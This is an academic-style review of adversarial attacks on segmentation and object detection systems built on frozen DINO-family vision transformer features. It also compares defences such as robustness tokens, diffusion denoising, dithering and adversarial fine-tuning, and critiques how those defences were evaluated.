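They argue that an attacker has to disrupt DINO's "entire attention mechanism" to spoil these masks. But the [CLS] row in the last layer can change without the rest of the attention changing, so the result can't be assumed to hold for a segmentation head that uses patch tokens.

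### Is the segmentation module to blame?

Çağatan and colleagues propose a different explanation for segmentation failures. They attached DeepLabV3+, a multi-layer convolutional segmentation module, to eight frozen ResNet-50 backbones. Under attack, every system lost an average of 73 to 84 per cent of its mIoU, regardless of how its backbone was trained. Because the losses were so similar, they infer that the attacks mainly target the segmentation module rather than the backbone.

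The inference is weak because the scores would also be uniform if the attacks severely disrupted every backbone's features. All the attacks used the complete system, so they could exploit the backbone and the module together.

Averaging scores across attacks also makes the systems look more alike than they are. Frozen DINO scores 77.0 on PASCAL VOC without an attack. Its score falls to 0.02 under DAG, 0.4 under Alma, 6.2 under FMN, 6.9 under DDN, 12.1 under PGD and 30.9 under FGSM, but only to 75.3 under Asma. Because Asma barely lowers the score, it accounts for 57 per cent of DINO's average under attack. DAG and Alma can't reveal differences between backbones either, because they bring every score close to zero. Under DDN, the scores range from 3.0 for the supervised backbone to 11.1 for VICReg, which suggests that the backbone matters.

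The highest loss, 84 per cent for BYOL on Cityscapes, also depends on including Asma. Without it, DINO loses more than BYOL, 88 per cent against 86. Çağatan and colleagues further report that frozen backbones are slightly more robust than retrained ones on PASCAL VOC. For DINO, the frozen backbone averages 18.8 and the retrained one 16.4, but excluding Asma narrows the gap to 9.4 against 8.9.

Attacks that never use the segmentation module are a better test of whether it is to blame. Such attacks did nearly as much damage as attacks through the module in experiments by Pulfer and colleagues and by Kowalczuk and colleagues, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the module. But these experiments used vision transformers with simple heads, and the module could still be to blame in ResNet-50 with DeepLabV3+. Running a task-agnostic attack on the same eight systems would settle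 this.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested a DINO ViT-B that they had fine-tuned to keep its features stable under attack. Its clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC was 51, which EmbedAttack lowered to 30 and SegPGD lowered to 2. Knowledge of the head matters once the features are harder to move, because an attacker who has the head's class vectors can concentrate on the few directions that change labels, even if the features don't move far overall.

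The number of classes may also matter, as it seemed to in the two-class detectors that Musso and colleagues attacked. With a two-class linear head, only one direction in feature space can change a label. A system that separates road from everything else, or tumour from healthy tissue, might therefore resist a task-agnostic attack better than the 21-class systems tested here.

### DINOv3

A literature search found no attack results for segmentation on frozen DINOv3 features. *SegDINO* (2025) describes one system that an attacker could target. The system takes patch tokens from several layers of a frozen DINOv3, upsamples them to a common resolution, concatenates them and passes them to a small decoder, which is the only part that is trained.

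A decoder that uses several layers could be more or less robust than one that uses only the last. Perturbations often grow in the later layers, so tokens from earlier layers may still contain usable information when those from the last layer don't. But the backbone is public, so the attacker can include tokens from several layers in the loss. A test should therefore compare an attack on the last layer with one on all the layers the decoder uses, at the same PSNR.

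## What happens to object detection built on frozen features?

An object detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds. Faint attacks that ruin segmentation on frozen DINOv2 features would probably ruin detection too, because detection heads also depend on the patch tokens. But a literature search found no attack on an object detector with a frozen DINOv2 or DINOv3 backbone, so this harm is inferred from the feature and segmentation results, and its size is unknown. (The detectors of AI-generated images that Musso and colleagues attacked classify whole images and draw no boxes.)

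Object detectors built on frozen features differ in what an attacker has to disturb. Some developers train a detection head on the features using human-drawn boxes. Others use no labels and find objects by grouping patches with similar internal vectors.

### A detection head on DINOv3

Siméoni and colleagues froze the largest DINOv3 and trained a detection head with 100 million parameters on its features. They believe the resulting model is the first competitive detector with a frozen backbone. The head is a variant of DETR. In its encoder, the patch tokens exchange information again through attention. Its decoder has a fixed set of learned queries, each of which collects information from the tokens and outputs either one box with a class or "no object".

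The detector reaches 65.6 mAP on COCO. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with a human-drawn box, measured by IoU, meets a set threshold. The score averages over thresholds from 50 to 95 per cent. The detector also scores 66.4 on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object in sketches, cartoons and other unusual images. COCO-O tests robustness to these unfamiliar images, not to attacks.

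The segmentation results don't show how far mAP would fall if an attacker shifted the patch tokens without access to the detection head. A linear segmentation head scores each patch separately, whereas this detection head can combine evidence from many tokens and may tolerate some damaged ones. But the strict overlap thresholds penalise even small shifts of a box. The detector also runs at a resolution of 2,048 pixels, and a square image of that size has 12.6 million colour values for the attacker to adjust, 84 times as many as a 224-pixel image.

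An attack could also target the head's own attention. *Corrupting Attention* extends its attack from DETR to DINO, a detection transformer in which each token attends to only a few sampled locations. This DINO is unrelated to the self-supervised backbone of the same name. The paper also cites earlier work in which attacks transferred easily between DETR variants but much less well to convolutional detectors such as Faster R-CNN.

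Some detection heads use more than the last layer. *SOCO* (2026) describes a system that predicts 3D boxes from patch tokens in four layers of a frozen encoder, such as DINO, DINOv2 or DINOv3. As with *SegDINO*, an attacker could target all four layers at once.

### Objects without labels

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, present LOST, which draws one box per image using only DINO's last-layer keys. They assume that an object covers less area than the background, so that its patches resemble fewer other patches. LOST works as follows:

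1. Take the key k_p of every patch p, joined across all attention heads.
2. Count the patches q for which k_p · k_q ≥ 0. This number is the degree of p.
3. Choose the patch with the lowest degree as the seed.
4. From the 100 patches with the lowest degrees, keep those whose keys have a dot product of at least 0 with the seed's key. Call this set S.
5. Mark every patch q for which Σ_{s∈S} k_q · k_s ≥ 0, and draw a box around the connected region that contains the seed.

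TokenCut, from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, uses the same keys but considers all patches together. It links two patches with a weight of 1 if the cosine similarity of their keys is at least 0.2, and with a weight of ε = 0.00001 otherwise. It then looks for a split into groups A and B that makes this cost small:

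Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B)/C(A, V) + C(A, B)/C(B, V)

C is the total weight of the links between two groups, and V is the set of all patches. Finding the best split exactly would take too long, so TokenCut solves (D − E)y = λDy, where E contains the link weights and D contains the total link weight at each patch. The solution with the second-smallest λ gives one number per patch, and TokenCut splits the patches at the mean. It treats the group containing the number with the largest absolute value as the object. Wang, Shen and colleagues call this set of numbers an attention map, although it contains no attention weights.

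MaskCut finds several objects by repeating this procedure, each time masking out the patches it has already assigned to an object. In *Cut and Learn for Unsupervised Object Detection and Instance Segmentation*, Wang, Girdhar and colleagues (2023) run the procedure three times per image. MaskCut also uses key similarities, from a DINO ViT-B with 8-pixel patches.

A simpler baseline, DINO-seg, does use the [CLS] attention map. It keeps the 60 per cent of patches with the highest weights and draws a box around the largest connected region. The usual score for all these methods is CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the box has an IoU above 50 per cent with a labelled object. With DINO ViT-S/16, the scores on clean images are:

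| Method | What it uses | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO, 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-seg | [CLS] attention, best attention head | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | Keys | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | Keys | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

On VOC 2007, DINO-seg's other five attention heads score only 21.6 to 36.2. LOST's score drops to 50.5 when it uses values instead of keys, and to 30.8 when it uses queries. With keys from a supervised DeiT it scores 16.9, so LOST depends heavily on the structure of DINO's keys.

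### How one patch can move the box

Suppose an image has only 16 patches:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bird | bird | grass | grass |
| B | bird | bird | grass | grass |
| C | grass | grass | grass | grass |
| D | grass | grass | grass | stone |

For simplicity, each key has two numbers: (−0.6, 0.8) for bird, (1, 0) for grass and (0.05, −1) for stone. The dot product of grass and bird is −0.6, that of stone and bird is −0.83, and that of stone and grass is 0.05. The stone therefore only just counts as similar to the grass. Now an attack changes the stone's key to (−0.05, −1), which turns its eleven similarities with grass negative:

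| Patch | Degree, clean | Degree, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 4 | 4 |
| Grass | 12 | 11 |
| Stone | 12 | 1 |

In the clean image, the seed is a bird patch and the box fits the bird exactly. In the attacked image, the stone becomes the seed. No other patch has a positive dot product with it, so the box shrinks to patch D4 and misses the bird. Yet the stone's new key has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with its old one, and the other 15 keys are unchanged. A high average feature similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that LOST still works.

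The box can also be wrong when the seed is right. Suppose patches A3 and C1 contain a little of the bird's wing and narrowly fail the test in step 5. If an attack makes both pass, the box grows from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3 patches. Its IoU with the bird is then 4/9, or 44 per cent, so it is a miss under CorLoc.

The change to the stone would not affect TokenCut, because 0.05 and −0.05 are both below its threshold of 0.2. Even with a threshold of 0, it would find the bird. TokenCut chooses the split with the lowest score, and separating the bird would score about 3.4ε, compared with 15.1ε for the stone, because the formula penalises very small groups. An attacker would have to alter a larger region, which may be possible because a faint perturbation can change every patch.

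Moving TokenCut's threshold between 0 and 0.3 changes its score on VOC 2007 only from 67.4 to 68.8, so similarities close to the threshold have little effect on the average result for clean photographs. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker can look for the similarities that matter most in a particular image.

### Same attention map, different box

LOST can fail even when the last layer's attention map doesn't change, because adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged but alters the similarities between keys. In the grid, adding (2, 0) to all 16 keys makes every dot product between keys positive. The box then covers the whole image, and its IoU with the bird is 25 per cent. It is unknown whether a faint perturbation could shift DINO's keys this uniformly.

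A change in the last layer's [CLS] query can move DINO-seg's box, but not the boxes from LOST and TokenCut. Pictures of disturbed [CLS] attention maps are therefore not evidence that LOST and TokenCut fail.

Feature attacks are more relevant. The last layer computes its keys from the tokens that layer 11 outputs, and Pulfer and colleagues' attack on those tokens in DINOv2 badly damaged segmentation. Such an attack would probably make LOST and TokenCut less accurate too, but the original experiments with both methods used DINO, not DINOv2, and Pulfer and colleagues did not measure the effect on keys or bounding boxes.

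CutLER, the system that includes MaskCut, is less directly exposed to attacks on DINO's features. Wang, Girdhar and colleagues use MaskCut only to produce training masks for 1.3 million ImageNet images. They then train an ordinary detector on these masks, by default with a ResNet-50 backbone, and DINO does not run when the detector is in use. A perturbation computed on DINO's keys would therefore have to transfer to a different network to affect the detector.

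An attacker who could alter the training photographs might corrupt the masks instead. The training loss ignores predicted regions that barely overlap any MaskCut mask, so the detector can still learn to find objects that MaskCut missed. But a mask in the wrong place would remain a training target.

### Visible patches on ResNet-50 detectors

The closest measurements are for convolutional backbones. Çağatan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN detectors on eight frozen ResNet-50 backbones and attacked them with seven optimisers. The table gives mAP on INRIA Person, a collection of photographs of people, and on COCO:

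| Backbone training | INRIA: clean | INRIA: mean under attack | INRIA: lowest score | COCO: clean | COCO: mean under attack | COCO: loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 87.6 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 16.3 | 58 |
| Barlow Twins | 88.4 | 21.9 | 1.8 | 37.9 | 18.8 | 50 |
| SwAV | 86.6 | 20.5 | 1.1 | 38.5 | 16.9 | 56 |
| MoCoV3 | 87.4 | 18.4 | 2.0 | 40.5 | 17.9 | 56 |
| Supervised | 86.1 | 18.0 | 0.6 | 37.0 | 12.3 | 67 |
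| BYOL | 87.4 | 17.1 | 0.6 | 39.5 | 17.9 | 55 |
| VICReg | 88.4 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 57 |
| SimCLR | 87.7 | 13.1 | 0.8 | 32.2 | 12.8 | 60 |

(The supplement gives the supervised detector's clean INRIA score as 87.67, identical to SimCLR's, which may be a copying error.)

Çağatan and colleagues used T-SEA (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an attack designed to produce one visible patch that works on many images. It pastes the patch onto the centre of every person the detector finds and optimises the patch until the detector's confidence drops. Because the patch makes a large change to part of each person, these results are weak evidence about what a faint 40 dB perturbation of the whole image would do.

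Covering part of a person can by itself lower a detector's score. Huang and colleagues scored Faster R-CNN on a scale where its detections in the clean images count as 100 mAP. Plain grey, white or random-noise patches lowered the score to between 60 and 63, and a patch optimised on another detector, YOLO v2, lowered it to 16. Çağatan and colleagues list no scores for plain patches, but their PGD patches left the DINO detector at 79.7 mAP. Covering people therefore probably explains little of the drop to between 1 and 4 mAP under four of the other optimisers.

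PGD's failure on INRIA also distorts the averages. It left every frozen detector above 74 mAP, although in Huang and colleagues' experiments it lowered YOLO v5 to 1.6, about as far as the other optimisers did. The attack's settings are a more likely explanation than robust backbones. In Çağatan and colleagues' full results, PGD and a related method, BIM, account for 87 per cent of DINO's average under attack. Most of DINO's lead over SimCLR comes from BIM, under which DINO scores 54.9 and SimCLR 6.8. Under the other five optimisers, DINO averages 3.9 and SimCLR 2.0. An attacker who tries all seven leaves no detector above 2.1 mAP.

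Çağatan and colleagues take the supervised detector's "consistent weakness" as a sign that self-supervised training helps. With frozen backbones on INRIA, however, BYOL, VICReg and SimCLR have lower averages than the supervised detector. The COCO results support their view better, since the supervised detector has both the lowest average and the lowest single score, 9.1. Retraining the backbone doesn't seem to help DINO on INRIA, where its average is 18.7 after retraining and 22.0 when frozen.

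ResNet-50 has no patch tokens or attention maps, so none of these scores can be carried over to DINOv3. Huang and colleagues point out that the part of T-SEA that randomly varies the strength of a network's layers during the attack doesn't work directly on transformers. One patch lowered a version of DETR to 2.05 mAP, which suggests that detectors with transformer parts can be just as fragile, but DETR's backbone was also convolutional.

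### How to measure the harm

A direct test could be to train the same DETR-style head on frozen features from DINOv2 and a smaller DINOv3, then attack COCO's validation images at 40 dB. One attack should aim only to change the patch tokens, and another should use the detector's own loss. Comparing the two would show how much an attacker gains from access to the detection head, with random noise at 40 dB as a baseline.

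The test should also separate the ways detection can fail. An attack may remove an object's box, shift it, give it the wrong class, or add a box where there is no object. Scoring the boxes with and without classes would reveal mislabelled objects, and counting confident boxes on empty background would reveal false detections.

LOST needs a different loss because its yes/no similarities give PGD no useful gradient. The attacker can replace each count with a smooth version,

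d_p ≈ Σ_q sigmoid(k_p · k_q / t)

where a small t makes the result close to the original degree. The attack then lowers the degree of a background patch until that patch becomes the seed. CorLoc also needs a reference point. EdgeBoxes, an older method that proposes boxes from the edges in an image, scores 31.1 on VOC 2007. If LOST fell below that, DINO's keys would have become a worse guide to objects than simple edges.

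The most informative experiment would run DINO-seg, LOST, TokenCut and a trained head on the same attacked images, using the same DINO backbone. DINO-seg uses the [CLS] attention map, LOST and TokenCut use the keys, and the trained head uses the output tokens. If only DINO-seg's boxes moved, the attack would have changed the map without harming the features that the other detectors need. If the other boxes moved while the map stayed the same, monitoring the map would not reveal the attack.

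## Which defences help, and what do they protect?

Of the defences tested on frozen DINO and DINOv2 features, only diffusion denoising with strong noise has preserved most of the segmentation score against an attacker who built the whole defence into the attack. It lowers mIoU on clean images by 18 points. Two other defences, secret extra tokens and dithering, reduce the clean score less, but their tests were weaker.

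An attack is informed if the attacker knows of the defence and includes it when computing the attack. Even then, a score under attack measures robustness to that attack only. For example, the visible patch of Lovisotto and colleagues left DeiT-B with 13.1 per cent accuracy, but *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* reports that a different loss and optimiser lowered this to 0.

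### Retraining the head

Rando and colleagues wanted a defence that needs little computing power, so they kept DINO ViT-S frozen and tried to make only the classifier robust. They grouped 93,600 ImageNet images into nine classes, such as dog, bird and insect. An ordinary linear head reaches 97.3 per cent accuracy on this task.

Their first method was adversarial training, which looks for

min over θ of the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(g_θ(f(x + δ)), y)

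For each image x with label y, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss of the current head g. Training then updates the head's parameters θ to reduce that loss, while the backbone f stays the same. A linear head didn't generalise well, so Rando and colleagues used one with three hidden layers. This head withstood very small perturbations, but its accuracy collapsed at larger budgets.

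A larger head would not have helped, as a small example shows. Suppose the backbone reduces every image to one number, 2 for dogs and −2 for cats. If the attacker can shift this number by up to 1, a head that splits at zero is always right. If the attacker can shift it by up to 3, a dog's number can fall anywhere between −1 and 5, and a cat's anywhere between −5 and 1. An image at 0 could then be either animal, and no head can label it correctly for both. Training the head can move its boundary but can't remove the overlap, which comes from the backbone. In a two-dimensional projection of DINO's features, the attacked images had moved to a region where the classes were no longer separable.

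Rando and colleagues then trained a linear head on a mixture of clean images and images attacked in advance, without recomputing the attack as the head improved. They also built a system with two heads, in which a detector decides whether an image has been attacked and passes it to the appropriate head. These are accuracies in per cent, with both defences trained on PGD at 0.03:

| Defence | Clean | PGD 0.001 | PGD 0.03 | FGSM 0.03 | C&W | PGD 0.03 from DINO ViT-B |
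|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 89.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 7.7 |
| Head trained on a mixture | 93.3 | 91.6 | 98.7 | 89.8 | 86.6 | 66.0 |
| Detector and two heads | 96.9 | 88.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 5.7 | 43.3 |

Rando and colleagues computed every attack on an undefended model, so the high scores don't show that these systems are robust. The head trained on a mixture does better on PGD images than on clean ones, which suggests it learned to recognise the attack.

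Another of their results supports this. A head trained only on PGD images labelled 99.9 per cent of such images correctly but only 0.6 per cent of clean ones, far below the 11 per cent expected from guessing among nine classes. PGD probably pushes images of each class towards a predictable wrong class, and the head learned to map them back to the right one. An attacker who pushed the images towards different classes might defeat this head.

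### Detecting attacked images

The detector in the two-head system is a single linear layer on DINO's 1,536 [CLS] values. Trained on PGD attacks with a budget of 0.03, it was 99.5 per cent accurate against attacks with the same budget and 99.6 per cent accurate at 0.1. At 0.001 its accuracy was 50.2 per cent, no better than chance. Missing such small perturbations matters little, because the undefended classifier still classifies 89.2 per cent of those images correctly.

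The detector's failure on C&W, which uses minimal perturbations, is more serious. Its accuracy was only 56.5 per cent, so most C&W images went to the ordinary head, which mislabelled them. The detector seems to respond to the large shifts that PGD causes in the features, and an attack can succeed with smaller ones.

Rando and colleagues left informed attacks to future work. Such an attack would be easy to write because the detector is differentiable. The attacker could add the detector's output to the PGD loss and search for an image that misleads the classifier but that the detector classifies as clean.

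### Ten secret tokens

*Robustness Tokens* adds a few learned vectors to the image tokens and leaves every parameter of the backbone unchanged. For a set of extra tokens r, Pulfer and colleagues maximise

L(r) = cos(f([r, x]), f(x)) + cos(f([r, x_adv]), f(x))

The first term keeps the features of clean images close to what they were without the extra tokens. The second pulls the features of an attacked image, x_adv, towards those of the clean image. Both terms use the [CLS] and patch outputs as features.

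With ten tokens, the defence for ViT-S consists of 3,840 numbers. Training takes about 200 steps with eight images each. A single token helps a great deal, and using more than ten brings little or no further gain.

Pulfer and colleagues trained new linear heads for each version of DINOv2 and attacked the heads' predictions at a PSNR of at least 40 dB. Without the extra tokens, none of the four models below kept more than 4.7 mIoU on ADE20K or 0.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. With them, the results were:

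| DINOv2 model | Clean mIoU without tokens | Clean mIoU with tokens | mIoU under attack | ImageNet accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 41.0 | 40.6 | 24.6 | 31.9 |
| ViT-B | 45.1 | 45.0 | 23.4 | 50.0 |
| ViT-L | 45.1 | 45.5 | 21.2 | 62.9 |
| ViT-G | 46.6 | 47.2 | 23.3 | 63.1 |

The defence changes performance on clean images only slightly. ViT-S loses 0.4 points in segmentation and 1.5 in classification, while ViT-G gains slightly in both. Larger models benefit more in classification but not in segmentation, where ViT-S keeps 61 per cent of its clean score under attack and ViT-G keeps only 49 per cent.

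After a task-agnostic attack, the tokens raise the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features from about 0.1 or less to around 0.9. The segmentation attack still costs at least 16 points of mIoU, so restoring most of the features' direction is not enough to restore the mask. (The similarity comes from ImageNet and a different attack, so the two scores describe different images.)

Pulfer and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker has the architecture and all the original parameters. But they computed the attacks without the secret tokens, so they tested a transfer attack from the public model to the defended one. With the tokens, ViT-S kept 29.5 per cent accuracy and ViT-L kept 60.1 per cent under AutoAttack, which also targeted the original models. These results show that the tokens work against more than one optimiser, but they don't establish whether the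 tokens would stop an informed attacker.

The training objective has the same gap. It only uses attacks computed on the original model, so it does not train the tokens to resist attacks computed with them included. Ordinary adversarial training would recompute the attack with the current tokens at every step.

Pulfer and colleagues concede that an attacker could train a set of tokens and use it to compute a better attack. They hope the number of tokens and the layers where they enter would be hard to guess. Anyone could test this by training two sets from different random starts, computing the attack with one set and applying it to a model that uses the other. Computing the attack with the defender's own tokens would show how much protection remains if they leak.

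### Adding noise and removing it again

A defender can also clean the image before it reaches the backbone. Diffusion denoising adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a generative model to remove the noise. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, compute the noisy image as

x_t = √α_t (x + noise), with noise variance (1 − α_t)/α_t

A diffusion model trained on ImageNet estimates the clean image from a noisy one in one step. The number t sets the amount of noise, and the two settings compared were 10 (low) and 396 (high).

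The defended system was a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S with four tasks: classification and segmentation on PASCAL VOC, depth estimation on indoor scenes, and retrieval on the Oxford photographs. PGD had a limit of 3/255, which gives about 40 dB. Lower is better for depth error, and higher is better for the other scores:

| Noise | Attack | Accuracy | mIoU | Depth error | Retrieval mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
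| None | None | 94.9 | 79.3 | 0.55 | 84.5 |
| Low | None | 95.5 | 79.0 | 0.58 | 83.8 |
| Low | PGD | 46.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 81.7 |
| Low | PGD through the denoiser | 0.0 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| High | None | 80.6 | 61.3 | 0.79 | 62.0 |
| High | PGD | 79.4 | 61.5 | 0.8 | 64.6 |
| High | PGD through the denoiser | 64.5 | 52.4 | 1.1 | 54.6 |

With low noise, the defence has almost no downside and seems to protect retrieval completely if the attacker leaves the denoiser out of the attack. If the attacker includes it, the scores fall almost to those of an undefended model. SIA reduces the low-noise version's accuracy to 2.2 per cent even when it is not adapted to the defence.

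High noise gives real protection, but it damages clean images. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the photograph, so the mask was empty. Larger backbones are affected too. For ViT-L, high noise lowers the mIoU on clean images from 76.9 to 63.2 and raises the depth error by 57 per cent.

With the high-noise defence, the informed attack lowers accuracy from 80.6 to 64.5 per cent, although Belousov and colleagues describe the defence as effective against every attack they tried. A better attack could probably lower accuracy further. The informed attack draws one random noise pattern per step, and averaging the gradient over several patterns would give a more reliable direction.

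The attacker also gains from knowing the noise level. An attack computed entirely through high noise would fail if the defence were switched off, leaving the model with 93.3 per cent accuracy. Varying the noise level during the attack is a compromise that lowers the mIoU to 45.9 against the low-noise defence and 57.7 against the high-noise one.

### Dithering and blur

Dithering reproduces an image with only a few levels per colour channel, as old newspapers reproduced grey with black dots. *Dithering Defense* uses the Floyd–Steinberg method, which processes the pixels in order, rounds each to the nearest level, and passes the rounding error to unprocessed neighbouring pixels. With levels of 0, 127.5 and 255, a pixel of value 100 becomes 127.5, and the method darkens those neighbours by a total of 27.5 to compensate.

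A perturbation of three grey levels is much smaller than the rounding steps of 127.5, but it can change which way a pixel rounds. This alters the surrounding dot pattern and scrambles the fine detail of the attack. Dithering roughly preserves local averages, so a perturbation that changes the average colour of a larger area can survive. An optional Gaussian blur smooths out the dots after dithering.

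The main tests again use DINOv2 ViT-S at about 40 dB:

| Defence | Clean mIoU | mIoU, SIA | mIoU, informed SIA | Clean retrieval | Retrieval, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 21.3 | – | 84.5 | 0.6 |
| Blur only | 71.2 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 82.1 | 75.1 |
| Three levels | 73.0 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 77.1 | 72.0 |
| Three levels and blur | 72.1 | 64.6 | 63.2 | 77.1 | 71.7 |
| High-noise diffusion | 61.3 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 58.2 |

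Much of the benefit comes from the blur. Against PGD, blur alone keeps an mIoU of 69.4, and adding dithering raises this only to 71.4. Against SIA, dithering adds more, with gains of 7 points in segmentation and 10 in classification, and it reduces the depth error from 0.92 to 0.80. In retrieval, blur alone does better than three-level dithering with or without blur, on both clean and attacked images.

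The number of levels matters more without blur. Two levels destroy so much detail that the classification score on clean images falls to 27.5 per cent. Twenty levels keep that score at 94.9 per cent but do not stop the attack. Three to five levels were the best compromise for ViT-S.

Larger backbones seem to tolerate the dots better. In retrieval, using three levels without blur lowered ViT-L's score on clean images by only 0.3 points. With this defence, ViT-L scored 88.9 under SIA, the same as it scored on clean images without the defence. The comparison across backbone sizes covers only retrieval and attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

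Dithering also works for PaliGemma, whose frozen image encoder is hard to retrain without disturbing its connection to the language model. On open questions, PaliGemma scored 77.1 per cent without an attack and 32.7 per cent under SIA. Dithering with three levels lowered the first score to 69.2 per cent but raised the second to 62.2 per cent.

### How informed was the informed attack?

Rounding gives PGD no useful gradient, because a small change in a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value. The informed attack in *Dithering Defense* therefore quantises the image during optimisation but computes the gradient as if it hadn't. It tries several numbers of quantisation levels, and quantises either at every step or at random in half of them. The table gives the worst of these results for the defender.

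When the informed attack quantises to three levels at every step, the same number the defence uses, accuracy with dithering and blur is 89.9 per cent. An attack that ignores the defence lowers it to 79.6 per cent. Knowing the defence shouldn't make an attacker weaker, so the optimisation probably failed. Even on the undefended model, quantising at every step raised accuracy under attack from 0.4 to 91.6 per cent. *Dithering Defense* attributes this to overly constrained gradients, yet it presents the small overall drop under the informed attack as confirmation that the defence is robust.

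The informed attack also isn't described as including the blur, which would be much easier to include than the dithering. Blur is linear, so the blurred attacked image is simply the blurred clean image plus the blurred perturbation:

B(x + δ) = Bx + Bδ

The 9 × 9 blur used here reduces stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next to about 5 per cent of their strength, while waves 32 pixels long keep about 91 per cent. An attacker who computes the gradient through the blur would therefore concentrate on broad patterns. Having fewer patterns to choose from would weaken the attack somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. With the low-noise denoiser, mIoU fell from 54.6 to 12.4 once the attacker included the denoiser in the attack, so the blur may also protect much less against an attacker who accounts for it.

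The comparison with diffusion has the same problem, because the attack imitates quantisation, which the diffusion defence doesn't use. *Dithering Defense* reports 63.2 mIoU for dithering with blur and 59.8 for high-noise diffusion under this attack, which it calls "the same adaptive threat". High-noise diffusion scored only 52.4 against PGD through its own denoiser. A fair comparison would attack each defence through all of its own steps.

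### Training the backbone on attacked images

If the features themselves overlap under attack, the most direct remedy is to change the backbone. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this on DINO ViT-B with a method called DeACL, which fine-tunes a copy f_R of the original encoder f without labels:

L = d(f_R(x), f(x)) + 2 d(f_R(x_adv), f_R(x))

Here d measures the difference in direction between two feature vectors. As with Robustness Tokens, one term preserves the clean features and the other pulls attacked features back toward them, but here training can change all the model's parameters. This modifies the backbone, so its owner has to refit the heads.

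Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet for 100 epochs, then trained a linear head for each task. They tested the task-agnostic EmbedAttack and attacks on each task's own head. In each cell, the first number is for the original encoder and the second for the fine-tuned one:

| Task | Clean | EmbedAttack | Attack on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94 → 91 | 1 → 73 | 0 → 2 |
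| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 76 → 72 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 3 |
| STL10, accuracy | 98 → 97 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 23 |
| ADE20K, mIoU | 27 → 24 | 1 → 14 | 1 → 1 |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 45 → 36 | 6 → 31 | 6 → 3 |
| Indoor depth, error | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

Protection against EmbedAttack carries over from classification to segmentation and depth, though less fully on ADE20K. The defence gives very little protection against attacks on the task, with a clear gain only on STL10, whose images come from ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning. It also lowers scores on clean images, by amounts ranging from about 1 per cent on STL10 to 20 per cent on Cityscapes.

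These low scores are more informative than many of the higher scores for other defences, because the attacker had the fine-tuned encoder and could compute gradients through the entire system. The scores may still understate what DeACL can do, because Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned with perturbations of up to 4/255 but tested at 8/255, which allows four times the squared error. They report no scores at 4/255.

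Most of the robustness appeared within the first 10 epochs, so longer training is unlikely to close the gap. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest also training against attacks on each intended task. That might help, but it would weaken the main appeal of a general backbone, which is that its owner doesn't need to know the tasks in advance.

Adversarial training can protect a classifier when the whole network is trained on the task. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, an adversarially trained DeiT-S correctly classified 66.4 per cent of clean ImageNet images and 35.6 per cent under attack with perturbations of up to 4/255. This network was trained with labels, and the test did not measure segmentation.

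*LORE* (2025) extends adversarial fine-tuning to DINOv2. It adds a constraint meant to limit damage to clean features, and a second network adjusts the constraint's weight during training. On DINOv2 ViT-S and ViT-B, at budgets of 8 and 16 grey levels, it reports higher and more stable clean accuracy than an earlier method, FARE. It also states that DINOv2 can become much more robust than CLIP under the same perturbations. The DINOv2 comparison with FARE tracks clean accuracy during training, so it doesn't answer the question Kowalczuk and colleagues raised about dense tasks.

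### Does any defence stabilise attention?

Adversarial training makes DeiT-S's attention maps look more like DINO's, and a similar change appears in XCiT, a related transformer. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* shows that the ordinary XCiT model has very long keys on seemingly random patches, while the adversarially trained one does not.

These pictures show clean images. A map is interpretable if it matches what a person sees in a photograph, but it is stable only if it stays similar when an attacker changes the photograph. DINO's maps are interpretable but not stable, as Naseer and colleagues showed by attacking them. Registers also make DINOv2's maps cleaner, but they don't protect against faint attacks.

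Adversarial training doesn't require stable attention either. Its loss penalises wrong outputs, so the network may learn value vectors or MLPs that tolerate a shift in attention. Attacks still make DeiT-S misclassify almost half of the images it classifies correctly without an attack, so its attention maps could change a great deal on those images.

*PatchGuard* measures attention on brain scans and reports that its adversarially trained ViT-B spread last-layer attention over more patches than the ordinary one. But spread, like entropy, doesn't depend on which patches receive the attention, so this result doesn't show that the maps are stable.

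A defence can target stability directly by adding the attention shift to the training loss. *Can't Fool Me* (2021) does this for a transformer that processes video frames:

L = L_out + β · average of ‖A − A_adv‖

L_out is the loss on the model's predictions under attack, A and A_adv are the clean and attacked attention matrices, and β is the penalty's weight. In the example for a model trained without this penalty, the two matrices look close overall but differ significantly for many frames. The penalty uses the average over attention heads, so it would not change if two heads swapped maps. The matrices relate frames to one another, so the example can't show whether a map would stay on an object within an image.

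The same term could go into the objective for Robustness Tokens, leaving the backbone frozen. It would help only to the extent that shifts in attention cause the damage.

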